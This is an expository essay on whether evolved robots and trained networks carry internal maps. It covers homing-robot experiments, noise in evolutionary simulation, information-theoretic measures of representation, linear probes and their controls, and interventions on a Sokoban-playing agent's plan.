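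The homing robot's recurrent connections could have done the same, for instance by distinguishing two places with equal light. But such a map would exist only in the changing recurrent activity, which Floreano and Mondada froze. Their test could therefore miss a map that depended on memory, and a light gradient alone could look like a map. Finding a memory-dependent map requires measuring how much information the network's internal state carries about the environment beyond what the current sensor readings provide. Later researchers called this quantity R.

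### Moving the lamp

In a follow-up, Floreano moved the lamp to the top right corner of the arena and left the charger in the top left. The robot went to the lamp and stayed near it until its battery ran out. In another test, the lamp and charger were in their usual corner, but the charger no longer refilled the battery. The robot again explored the area until its battery ran out, but in tighter loops. Floreano suggested that the loops around the moved lamp were wider because the robot was looking for the black paint.

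Mondada and Floreano had seen much the same when they removed the paint and switched off recharging. They thought the robot was combining its perception of the light with an internal representation of its location. But a simple reflex would produce the same behaviour. If a low battery makes the robot steer towards the lamp, it will keep doing so when nothing recharges the battery. Floreano came close to this explanation when he wrote that the robot had learned to associate certain values of light intensity and direction with the location of the charger.

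The robot could still have had a map even though it drove to the wrong corner. The lamp was its only landmark for finding the charger, so any map would have had to be aligned with the lamp. One reviewer of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* noted that when experimenters move a prominent visual cue, the preferred directions of a rat's head-direction cells all rotate together with the cue. A map in the robot could likewise have rotated with the lamp and led the robot to the wrong place.

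Floreano then tested how quickly the robots could adapt to a moved lamp. He put the lamp in each of the three other corners in turn, each time starting from the population of generation 240 and evolving it for 80 more generations. Scores fell at first, but not dramatically. When the lamp was in one of the two corners next to the charger, it took about 20 generations to produce a controller as good as the best one in the original arena, less than a tenth of the 240 generations in the original run. When the lamp was in the corner diagonally opposite the charger, the best controllers recovered even faster.

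Floreano attributed the difference to how the map had to change. When the lamp was in a neighbouring corner, evolution had to rotate the map, which meant changing several weights. When the lamp was diagonally opposite, evolution only had to reverse the map, and changing a few important weights might be enough. He reasoned that this shortcut would help only controllers that already had a correctly oriented map. Consistent with this, the best controllers recovered very quickly in the diagonal layout, but the population's average fell and recovered much as it did in the other two layouts.

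A relearned link between the light and the charger would explain these results equally well. In the original arena, a robot with a low battery could get home by driving towards the light. With the lamp diagonally opposite the charger, it could get home by driving away from the light. The two light sensors, one at the front of the robot and one at the back, have only ten connections to the hidden units in total, and changing a few of these could be enough to reverse the robot's response. Only controllers that already responded well to the light would benefit much from the reversal, so the average would recover more slowly than the best.

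With the lamp in a neighbouring corner, the charger is at neither the brightest nor the darkest point of the arena. It is 40 or 45 cm from the lamp, while the furthest corner is about 60 cm away. Driving towards or away from the light no longer leads to the charger, so the robot needs an additional rule, such as driving to the lamp and then continuing along the wall. Homing should therefore take longer to evolve, whether or not the robot has a map.

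Floreano also took the population that had adapted to the lamp in the bottom left corner, put the lamp back above the charger, and evolved the population for another 30 generations. The scores dropped very little at first, and he concluded that adapting to the new layout had not erased what the robots had learned in the old one. He attributed this knowledge to the population as a whole, not to any single network. But the robots may not have needed to remember the old layout, because a robot that drove to the lamp and then along the wall would have crossed the charger as soon as it reached the lamp.

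The update rule makes it unclear what "rotating the map" would involve. If Floreano had moved the lamp and immediately measured v_h4 with its recurrent input clamped, the contours in the middle of the arena would have turned with the light before any weight had changed. Evolution could then have restored homing either by turning the contours back towards the charger, as Floreano supposed, or by leaving them as they were and changing only how the robot moved in response to the light. Contour maps of the re-evolved controllers would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but Floreano reported only the controllers' scores and lifetimes.

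## The same task solved without a map

In *Noise and the pursuit of complexity*, Seth (1998) evolved controllers for the homing task in simulation and examined what the robots responded to. Some robots kept returning to the charger while ignoring both the lamp and the battery level. They drove straight, turned at walls, and crossed the charger because of the shape of the arena.

Seth designed the experiment to test whether random variation in a simulation leads evolution towards more complex behaviour, not to look for maps. Homing was a convenient task because Floreano and Mondada had already evolved it on a real robot.

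### Evolution with high and low noise

Seth simulated the Khepera, its arena and its battery on a computer. The network had the same layout as in 1996, and the score was again V(1 − i). (Seth describes V as the average wheel speed "taken as a vector". If this means that opposite rotations cancelled out, spinning on the spot would have scored nothing, whereas in 1996 it could score quite well.)

Each controller drove the robot in twelve trials. In the high-noise condition, the program added random errors to the proximity, light and floor readings, and to the robot's position, heading and rate of turn. A robot that hit a wall reappeared near it with a large random change of heading and speed. Between trials, the program also varied the size of the arena, the radius of the charger and the angle over which the light sensors could detect the lamp. In the low-noise condition, nothing varied between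 trials and the errors within a trial were very small.

Both conditions produced equally fit robots, so nobody could have told from the scores that they worked differently. Seth analysed six robots from each condition, testing all twelve in simulation with little noise. In the normal arena their paths looked much alike. The differences appeared when Seth removed something:

| Test | Low-noise robots | High-noise robots |
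|---|---|---|
| Normal arena | Reach the charger repeatedly | Reach the charger repeatedly |
| Black paint removed, no recharging | Drive as before | Go to the charger's corner and search around it |
| Lamp removed | Drive as before | Start out fairly straight, then circle |
| Walls removed | Reaches the charger once in the whole series of runs | Reaches the charger considerably more often |

In the tests without paint and without the lamp, all six robots of each kind behaved as the table describes. For the test without walls, Seth compared one robot of each kind and extended the charger into a full circle around the lamp. The low-noise robot could not turn without a wall to trigger it. The high-noise robot could still turn, but it also did worse than usual, so it must have relied partly on the walls.

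Seth then sent short artificial signals into the networks' inputs and recorded the hidden units. Significantly more hidden units responded to the light and battery signals in the high-noise robots than in the low-noise ones. The low-noise robots seemed to depend more on their proximity sensors, but this difference was not statistically significant. When the robots were driving, the hidden units of the low-noise robots reacted almost only to walls.

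A low-noise robot had no obvious place to keep a map. Its recurrent connections could in principle have counted turns, but its hidden units were almost inactive in the test without walls. A fixed pattern of driving straight and turning at walls is enough to explain its behavior.

### Why noise removes the cheap solution

At 80 mm/s, a full charge lets a robot drive about 150 cm, or three to four times across an arena of 40 by 45 cm. A robot with a fixed routine therefore has to reach the charger within a few turns. If one turn leaves it heading 10° off its usual course, it will be about 7 cm to one side after 40 cm (40 × tan 10° = 7.1), and the charger extends only 8 cm from the corner. Further turns may add more error, and if the arena is a little longer than in the last trial, the routine's turns no longer match the positions of the walls.

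A robot that steers by the lamp can correct such errors on the way, because the lamp stays over the charger whatever the size of the arena. Noise therefore made the light and battery sensors worth using. Seth later summarised the result in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*: the networks combined several senses when the sensors were noisy and used only one when they were reliable.

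Seth grants that a more specific fitness function might have produced light-guided robots in the low-noise condition too, and does not claim that noise makes possible any behaviour that could not evolve without it. The simple score V(1 − i) allowed both solutions, and noise made one of them fail. High-noise runs also reached long lifetimes in fewer generations, which is surprising if noise makes the task harder. Seth's informal explanation is that noise removes some of the inferior solutions on which a population can get stuck.

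The high-noise controllers worked on real Kheperas without adjustment, in an improvised arena of wooden walls with a torch balanced at one corner. The real robots followed much the same paths as the simulated ones, apart from an occasional collision from which they usually recovered. The low-noise controllers did not transfer well. Seth had expected this because earlier work had found that controllers evolved in simulation need noise to work on a real robot, whose wheels slip and whose sensors give varying readings.

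This also helps to explain the 1996 robot, which evolved in a real arena and was therefore exposed to noise. It was clearly not like the low-noise robots, since it avoided the charger when its battery was full and went to the lamp when Floreano moved it. Seth notes in a footnote that Floreano and Mondada ran similar tests and saw behaviour like that of the high-noise robots, but drew a different conclusion about the network. They inferred an internal representation of the environment, while Seth inferred that the robots used the light to find the charger and could act on an internal state influenced by the remaining battery charge.

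A detail of the simulation supports Seth's more modest reading. The simulated light sensors appear to have responded to the lamp's direction, not its distance, so there was no gradient of brightness across the arena. If Seth had clamped the recurrent input, a hidden unit's activity across the middle of the arena could have taken only a few values, apart from noise, depending on which light sensor detected the lamp. Homing evolved anyway, so it does not require smooth contours like those of v_h4.

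But Seth did not look for a map in the high-noise robots, and their recurrent connections might have stored information about position that none of these tests would have revealed. The replication is enough to explain the behaviour without a map, but it does not prove that the high-noise robots, or the 1996 robot, had none.

### Finding a corner by reflex

Psychologists have faced the same problem with rats. In a reorientation experiment, an animal has to find its way back to one corner of a rectangular arena. If the arena's shape is the only cue, the animal can't tell the correct corner from the one diagonally opposite, because both have the long and short walls on the same sides. Rats often go to the opposite corner, a mistake psychologists call a rotational error. A well-known explanation is that rats have a "geometric module", a part of the mind that encodes the shape of their surroundings.

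Henrik Lund and Orazio Miglino evolved Khepera robots for this task in 1998. According to LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation*, the controller was only a set of weighted connections from the proximity sensors to the motors, and it was scored by how close the robot got to the goal. In trials from eight starting positions after 30 generations, the robot reached the correct corner 41% of the time and the opposite corner another 41%, much as rats do.

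When no wall was in range, the robot curved gently to the left. From all eight starting positions, this curve brought it to a long wall before a short one. It then turned left and followed the wall to a corner, where it stopped. If the long walls are on the north and south sides, a robot that meets the north wall ends up in the north-west corner, and one that meets the south wall ends up in the south-east corner. These corners are diagonally opposite, so the robot made the same error as the rats without any record of the arena's shape.

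The curve worked only in an arena of the right size, and even a slight change made the robot less accurate. In *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, Nolfi (2002) argued that robots with no internal state could do better. According to LibreTexts, Nolfi evolved robots for 500 generations in rectangles of different sizes, and they coped with all of them. These robots first drove into a corner and turned out of it in a particular way. After that, a wall about 45° to the left was always a long one, and a wall about 45° to the right was always a short one. Because the robot's own movements put the two kinds of wall on different sides, it could respond correctly to their relative lengths without measuring or storing either length.

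A failure in a new arena is therefore weak evidence that a robot had a map of the old one, since Lund and Miglino's robot failed too. Success in arenas of several sizes isn't strong evidence of a map either. Michael Dawson, who wrote the LibreTexts account, and two colleagues also built a LEGO robot called antiSLAM, with reflexes they designed by hand. It made rotational errors in a bare arena and combined wall and light cues in ways that resemble animal behaviour. They found that the robot's path was a crucial measurement, although studies of reorientation rarely report paths. The final corner alone could not show whether a robot had determined its location or followed a wall.

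None of this shows that rats navigate by the same reflexes, as Floreano and Urzelai acknowledge. They see the robots as proof that the biological evidence has at least one other explanation. Floreano's acceptance of this argument about rats is notable because the argument applies equally well to the homing robot.

Nolfi also argued that many agents fall between purely reactive ones and ones that rely on internal representations. An agent may store only its recent actions, but if its behaviour is regular, this record can indirectly carry information about its surroundings. The homing robot may have been an example. Its unit v_h4 changed its activity for two steps after each turn, and since the robot turned mainly at walls, this change also indicated that a wall was near.

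### Coping with self-caused signals

Some tasks seem to call for an internal model even when they don't involve finding a place. An animal's own movements stimulate its senses, and a standard theory is that the brain predicts this stimulation and subtracts it. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, built a simulation in which this strategy would work perfectly and tested whether a genetic algorithm would find it.

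Their simulated robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a recurrent network, and it had to approach a light. Each motor interfered with the light sensor on its own side:

sensor input = 0.5 × light + 0.5 × interference from the motor

The network received information about its motors' activity and could, in principle, calculate the interference. Garner and Egbert started from a population that had already evolved to approach the light without interference, then evolved it further with three kinds of interference.

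One kind of interference occurred only when a motor ran at more than about half its maximum output. The best robot kept its left motor just below that level, between −0.42 and −0.32, whereas its ancestor's typical output had been −0.82. This kept the left sensor free of interference but slowed the robot, even though the score rewarded reaching the light quickly. Another kind grew with the square of the motor's output, so no moving robot could avoid it. In that case, the best robot produced its strongest bursts on the right just as the light came into view of the right sensor, so that the interference amplified the real signal. This robot had come to depend on the interference it was supposed to filter out, and when Garner and Egbert removed all of it, the robot could approach the light from only two of twelve positions.

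The remaining kind of interference rose and fell continually, faster when the motor ran faster. The best robot sped up this interference and circled the light more slowly, which made the two signals easier to tell apart. Two sensor thresholds that evolution had set in advance completed the separation, without the network having to predict the next wave.

The starting population limits what we can conclude from this experiment. A short series of mutations may have been more likely to adjust an existing way of driving than to build a predictor, even if a predictor would have scored higher. Garner and Egbert make this point, at least about the avoidable interference. The same bias could affect a homing robot. If steering by the lamp evolves early and works fairly well, later mutations may refine it instead of building a map.

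Garner and Egbert also answer the objection that their task was too easy to need a representation. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves absent or imaginary things, or requires different responses to nearly identical inputs. Garner and Egbert agree that their task was not representation-hungry, and regard this as their main result. Two inputs may be identical while a robot sits still, but the robot can move until they differ.

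### How far a home vector can go

The homing robot could see its lamp from anywhere in the arena, which made its task easy in one respect. A robot that travels out of sight of home needs to store some information, but this may be much less than a map. On flat ground, a home vector is only two numbers, the direction and distance back to the starting point.

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a system for small drones that combines a home vector with visual memory. It is based on the short flights that honeybees make around the hive before they travel further. The drone first flies around its home, taking pictures in all directions and tracking its position by adding up its own movements (path integration). This gives it an approximate home vector for each picture, and a small neural network learns to produce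 the vector from the picture alone.

The drone can then fly far away and return in a nearly straight line by path integration. Path integration errors grow during the flight, so the drone usually arrives somewhat off target. If it arrives within the area it learned, the network guides it home by sight. In simulation, this area needed to cover only about 0.25% to 10% of the total flight area.

The network can be small partly because its output need not be accurate. Suppose the drone is 10 m from home and flies 1 m in a direction that is wrong by 40°. It is then √(10² + 1² − 2 × 10 × 1 × cos 40°) = 9.3 m from home, which is still closer than before, and it can take a new picture and correct its course. Ou and colleagues found that angular errors within the learned area of a simulated forest were mostly below about 40°, and homing generally works as long as they stay below 90°.

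On real flights of 30 to 110 m, the drone returned to within half a metre of home every time, usually with a 3.4-kB network. With a 42-kB network, it returned from 70% of flights of 200 to 600 m in a large open area. It succeeded on 80% of these flights in light winds and 50% in strong ones, though Ou and colleagues made only four or five full flights in each condition. They also had to put objects on the ground as landmarks. Detailed maps for conventional robots take up hundreds of megabytes even for modest areas.

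Bee-Nav's visual network has no recurrent connections, so near home the drone reacts to what it sees, using weights learned earlier. Further away, it relies on the stored home vector. Ou and colleagues state that the system does not yet involve a cognitive map as commonly defined, because it learns only the area around one home and uses the vector directly to steer. It cannot plan a route to any other place. They suggest that a drone that stored the positions of two places relative to home could subtract one vector from the other and fly directly between them, which would come much closer to Tolman's idea of a cognitive map.

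Bee-Nav shows how little a robot can store and still get home. It does not show whether evolution would find the same solution, because the controller was not evolved and its designers chose the home vector as the quantity to learn.

### When selection would favour a map

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. On this view, cognition is useful when things that matter to the agent vary and something it can observe reliably indicates how they vary. Seth adapts the idea to simple agents, but warns that complex behaviour does not imply a complex mechanism. For example, an ant that only dodges clumps of sand will follow a very complicated path across a beach.

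In Seth's low-noise arena, hardly anything varied, and a fixed habit was enough. In the high-noise arena, the robot's course and the positions of the walls varied, but the lamp still marked the direction of the charger, so the robots could rely on what they sensed at the time. Selection should favour memory only when current readings are not enough to determine what to do and earlier readings would help. Even then, a home vector may be enough unless, for example, a barrier blocks the direct way home and the agent has to know which way round is open, or the agent must travel between two places that are both away from home.

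An agent can solve a task that requires memory without storing the memory inside its network. Garner and Egbert cite an experiment by Randall Beer and Paul Williams in which an evolved agent had to compare an object with one it had sensed earlier. The agent moved in response to the first object, and its position then preserved the information. The network stored the information in its activity only when Beer and Williams prevented the agent from moving during the first presentation.

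## How to test whether a network stores and uses a map

Success at a task does not show what an agent's network contains, because the agent can store information in its own position or get home by following a lamp. Researchers therefore test whether the network's activity carries information that the sensors are not currently supplying, whether they can read a chosen quantity such as position from that activity, and whether the network uses that quantity to decide how to move. A network that passes all three tests may still be storing something simpler than a map.

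### Information beyond the present sensor readings

*The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2013) defines a quantity, R, that is positive when a network has information its sensors do not currently supply. R is zero for a digital camera. The camera's internal state corresponds closely to the scene in front of it, but only because the light has just put it in that state, and the paper explains that such a correspondence is not enough for a representation.

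The definition uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If something has two possible values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. Now let E be the state of the environment, S the sensor readings and M the state of the network's internal units. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for an observer who knows the sensor readings. H(E|S,M) is what remains if the observer also knows the internal state. Then

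R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M)

R is the number of bits an observer gains by looking inside the network after seeing its sensor readings. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, informally describe R as what a brain knows about its world "with its eyes closed".

Suppose a charger is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor. The table gives R for four invented robots.

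| Sensor | Memory | Uncertainty given the sensor | Uncertainty given sensor and memory | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | Copies the present reading | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Blank | Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blank | Right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Right 80% of the time | Holds an earlier, independent reading, also right 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

A memory that copies the sensor is like the camera. It matches the environment 80% of the time, but an observer who has already seen the sensor learns nothing more from it. When the sensor is blank, the observer can learn about the environment only from the memory. A memory that is right 90% of the time leaves H(0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so R is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

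In the clamped measurements of the homing robot, the recurrent input was frozen, so the hidden units responded only to the present sensor readings. An observer who knew those readings would have learned nothing more from the hidden units. H(E|S,M) therefore equals H(E|S), and R is zero, as it is for the copying memory, however orderly the contour maps look.

Testing whether the robot had a positive R while it drove would require its position, sensor readings and hidden activity from the same moments of free driving. The continuous readings would also have to be sorted into bins, and the bin size can distort the result. If the bins are so fine that each combination of sensor readings and hidden activities occurs only once, H(E|S,M) is zero whatever the network stores. If the sensor bins are too coarse, a hidden unit that only reacts to the light can seem to add information, because its activity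 preserves detail that the binning removed.

A positive R shows memory, but not necessarily memory of places. In the table's last row, the robot gains 0.18 bits just by keeping an old reading from an unreliable sensor. The brief change in the homing robot's unit v_h4 after each turn could also have given a positive R without a map, if the wall was already out of sensor range. Schossau and colleagues also point out that an agent may have information about an approaching threat and not respond to it, or do well using only its sensors, so R and success need not go together.

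### Memory in agents that catch blocks

Marstaller and colleagues measured R in simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent moves left or right along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid whose left and right edges join. A block two or four units wide falls for 20 steps and moves one unit sideways at each step, always in the same direction.

The agent has four sensors that look straight up, with a blind gap of two units in the middle. Each sensor registers only whether something is above it. Only three of the eight patterns of readings that can occur identify the block's size. For example, a block of either size can trigger the leftmost sensor alone. The agent also has to work out which way the block is moving, which takes readings from at least two moments, so a purely reactive strategy cannot solve the task.

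The experiment used two types of evolved network, each with four sensor units, two motor units and ten hidden units. One was a neural network with weighted connections. The other, called a Markov brain, consisted of on-off units joined by logic gates. In both types, evolution could change the wiring and what each connection computed. There were 200 runs for each type, each with a population of 100 and lasting 10,000 generations. A controller's fitness was the share of correct decisions it made over all 80 combinations of block size, direction and starting position.

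Marstaller and colleagues described the environment by four binary facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving. The sensor readings already show whether a sensor is active, so only the other three facts can contribute to R at a given moment. They acknowledge that this list reflects their own view of what matters. A network might store something useful that is not on the list, and R would not measure it.

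They also measured networks that had not evolved, which Floreano and Mondada had not done. They generated 100,000 random networks of each type and recorded how well each performed and how much R it had by chance. The two types started out alike on both measures. Over the generations, R rose in both types along a curve similar to the rise in fitness, and it reached higher values in the Markov brains. Average R stayed below 0.8 bits. Markov brains evolved to make all 80 decisions correctly in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural network made 77 correctly.

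At the end of the runs, Markov brains with more R tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.55), but the neural networks showed no significant relation between R and score (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories are harder to form with the weighted sums that neural networks use than with the arbitrary logic of Markov brains.

Their finding for fixed wiring is more relevant to the homing robot, whose connections could change only in strength. In an earlier experiment with neural networks of fixed layout, R stayed roughly constant while fitness rose. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) suggest that this is because recurrent networks keep some information about the past because of how they are built, and must evolve a use for it. If so, a positive R in the homing robot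 would not have shown that evolution put the information there, since random networks with the same layout might have had as much.

Marstaller and colleagues then compared the network's state with the environment one, two and three steps earlier to find out which moment the stored information described, still taking account of the present sensor readings. In both types of network, R was higher for the previous step than for the present one, and highest for two steps back. They suggest that the agents need about that long to detect a block's direction and pass the result through the network. The same calculation on a navigating robot could show whether its network keeps track of the robot's current position or holds a fading trace of earlier ones.

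Another test measures how much of a robot's next movement its current sensor readings alone can explain. In the Markov brains, these readings explained less as evolution went on, so the internal units must have been contributing more. This is indirect evidence that the networks used what they stored, but it does not identify which stored information they used.

### Information spread over several units

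Floreano and Mondada drew a separate contour map for each hidden unit. This method works best if each unit has a single function. Marstaller and colleagues studied one Markov brain that caught every small block and avoided every large one. They found that some units carried information about a single fact and others about several, and that information about most facts was spread over several units.

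Hintze and colleagues measured this spreading in a similar task, using Markov brains and two kinds of recurrent neural network. For each unit, they calculated R separately for the block's size, direction and location. They took the overlap between two of these facts to be the smaller of their R values, then added up the overlaps for all three pairs. For example, a unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A unit with information about only one fact scores 0.

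Simple recurrent networks, the kind most like the homing robot's network, showed the most spreading, and Markov brains showed the least. The simple recurrent networks also lost the most performance when the experimenters added noise to the sensors. Hintze and colleagues think the spreading caused this fragility, but they compared only three kinds of network, which also differ in other ways.

Sometimes single units reveal nothing. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, evolved Markov brains that received one random bit per step and had to repeat it after various delays, up to eight steps. In 100 of 250 runs, evolution produced a network that did this perfectly. In one such network, the output with the longest delay depended on two memory units in this way:

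| Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 only when units A and B differ. All four combinations of their states are equally common, so someone who recorded only A would find the output 1 half the time whether A was on or off. Recording only B would be equally uninformative, although the two units together determine the output exactly. Bohm and colleagues, who often found this arrangement, compare it to encryption in which each unit is the key to the other.

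A map in the homing robot could therefore have been invisible in any of its five single-unit contour maps. R can detect information stored this way if researchers calculate it for all the units jointly. But the number of possible joint states doubles with each on–off unit, so the calculation is feasible for ten units but not for the networks researchers now train.

Bohm and colleagues evolved agents that performed a block-catching task perfectly, although the block's size and direction could not be fully inferred from all eight memory units together, even near the end of the block's fall. They suggest that an agent may position itself so that later sensor readings indicate what to do, or that it may choose a movement and then lose the information it used to choose it. An agent can therefore score low on stored information and still behave perfectly.

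### Reading a quantity with a linear probe

For larger networks, researchers usually pick one quantity and train a second, much simpler model to predict it from the network's activity. If the simple model only takes a weighted sum, it is a linear probe. To read a robot's distance x from the west wall, for instance, the probe would be

x = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + c

where h₁ to hₙ are the activities of the hidden units. The researcher records many moments at which both x and the activities are known, finds the weights w and the constant c that give the smallest errors, and then tests the probe on new recordings. The network itself does not change. To read a category instead, such as which room the robot is in, the probe calculates one weighted sum per room and picks the largest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which became a common way of studying language models,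 along with its shortcomings.

A linear probe can find a quantity spread over many units, which contour maps of single units may miss. But a linear probe can fail even when the information is present. For example, no weighted sum of units A and B above, followed by a threshold, gives the right output in more than three of the four rows.

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could learn all four rows, but it may compute something that the original network never did. Hewitt and Liang make this point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, rather than to thermometers, as earlier researchers had.

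They proposed checking a probe on random labels. The researcher replaces the true answers with arbitrary ones and trains the same kind of probe again. Any success now comes from the probe's ability to memorise. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence that the network stores a map. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this comparison as the standard check.

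*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) trained small language models on nouns and the shapes that went with them, then used a linear probe to read the correct shape, out of ten, from the models' activity. The probe was right 99.2% of the time, against 11.5% with shuffled labels, so the models had certainly stored the pairings. But the main finding was that the models had encoded more than they could generalise. Even a very selective probe therefore does not show that a network can apply its information to new cases, which for a robot would include routes it has never driven.

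### Untrained networks and new environments

Random labels test whether the probe is too powerful, but not whether the network learned anything. A network with random weights may already preserve the quantity in a readable form, so probes also need to be tested on such a network. The same objection applies to the homing robot's contour maps.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows why it can matter to compare probe results with those from an untrained network. Linear probes could read several chemical properties from the activity of a network trained to design drug-like molecules. The experimenters then ran the same probes on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same 32,054 molecules. The scores for every property were within 0.036 of those for the trained network. For drug-likeness, the untrained network scored 0.581 and the trained one 0.586.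 Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained one could produce good molecules, but these probes could not detect what had changed.

Training matters more for some quantities than for others. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), probes on a large vision network estimated the positions of people and animals in computer-generated scenes. With the trained network, they explained 88% of the variation in position on average. With an untrained copy, they explained 41% for people but only 17% for animals, which were small in the images. A better-tuned probe raised the untrained figure to 66%, though a gap for animals remained. An experimenter who tested only the trained network, and only on people, would have credited training with much that the untrained network could already do.

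Researchers also have to choose test recordings carefully, because a robot's sensor readings and position change little from one step to the next. If they split the steps at random, nearly every test step has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and a probe can succeed by memorising. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) avoids this by putting each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set. A stricter test uses an environment that was not in the probe's training data. If a probe trained in some mazes can read position in others, the network probably encodes position consistently across mazes, rather than just having a separate response to each familiar spot.

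The most useful way to check a claim about memory is to compare a probe of the hidden units with a probe of the sensors. In the homing robot's arena, a probe that received only the two light readings might have located the robot quite well. Even if a probe of the hidden units did better, that would not prove memory, because a hidden layer can transform the current readings into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. A fairer test would feed the same sensor readings to two copies of the network, one running normally and one with its recurrent input clamped, and train a probe on each. If position were easier to read from the normal copy, the recurrent connections would probably be the reason. Another test would be to switch the lamp off in the middle of a trip and measure how long a probe could still locate the robot.

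Decoding a robot's position from its network's internal state does not show whether the robot uses that information. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a model that learns to compress images of a simulated agent in two rooms and to predict what comes next. A linear probe decoded the agent's position from the compressed images with a correlation of 0.998, and the agent's actions could be decoded too. The predictor's input contained everything it needed in a simple form, yet its training did not converge. Bohm and colleagues found a related problem in their evolved networks, where one set of units could predict another unit's next state only because it mirrored the units that caused that state.

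### Lesions and interventions

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change its activity and see how the agent's behaviour changes. In a lesion, they disable part of the network. Marstaller and colleagues did this one unit at a time, forcing each unit to stay off and then to stay on. If neither affected the agent's score, they concluded that the unit did nothing.

Lesion tests can miss stored information or falsely suggest it. If two units store the same information, disabling either one may have no effect because the other still holds it. A lesion that ruins the behaviour may do so for reasons unrelated to the information, such as the loss of a steady input when Floreano and Mondada cut the homing robot's recurrent connections.

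Knowing every connection in a network does not necessarily explain its behavior. Marstaller and colleagues translated one perfect block-catcher into eight logical rules, one for each of its six working hidden units and two motor units. Although the rules predict each unit's next state exactly, the researchers still describe the design as "epistemically opaque", meaning that the rules do not make clear how the network solves the task.

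An intervention is more informative when it has a specific predicted result. For example, a researcher can change the network's activity so that it should represent the charger as being on the left instead of the right. If the robot then goes left, the changed activity affects its behaviour as the interpretation predicts, whereas disabling a unit can only show that the unit was necessary. Researchers have recently made such changes to the activity of recurrent agents much larger than the homing robot.

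### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Their version had four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A bad push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

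The agent was a recurrent network trained by reward over 250 million moves, and no part of it was designed to predict what its moves would lead to. It had three layers and ran three rounds of recurrent computation before each move. In each layer, the memory had the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The designers had given each square its own place in the memory, but they had not specified what the agent would store there.

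Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square, the agent might store the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each answer could be one of four directions or "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from different levels. Each probe predicted one of the two directions from one square's 32 numbers, using 160 weights for the five possible answers.

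The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of a game, the decoded routes became more accurate as the agent kept computing.

Measuring R would not have revealed these routes. The agent sees the whole board, so its sensor readings leave no uncertainty about where anything is, and R for the present board must be zero. The network added a plan for its own future moves. A network can therefore have a rich and spatially organised internal state without remembering anything about its surroundings.

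To test whether the plan affected the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited its memory with the weights that the probe had learned. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for the answer "never", the edit is

g′ = g + w

They made this edit on squares along the short route. On a square at the start of the longer route, they added the weights for the direction that led along it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using the weights of untrained probes. The table gives the average success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

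| Layer edited | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases on average, with large differences between probes, so a meaningless disturbance can sometimes produce the predicted behaviour. This makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer weaker evidence than it would seem without the comparison. The edits to the agent's own route are much stronger evidence, since they worked at least 90% of the time in every layer.

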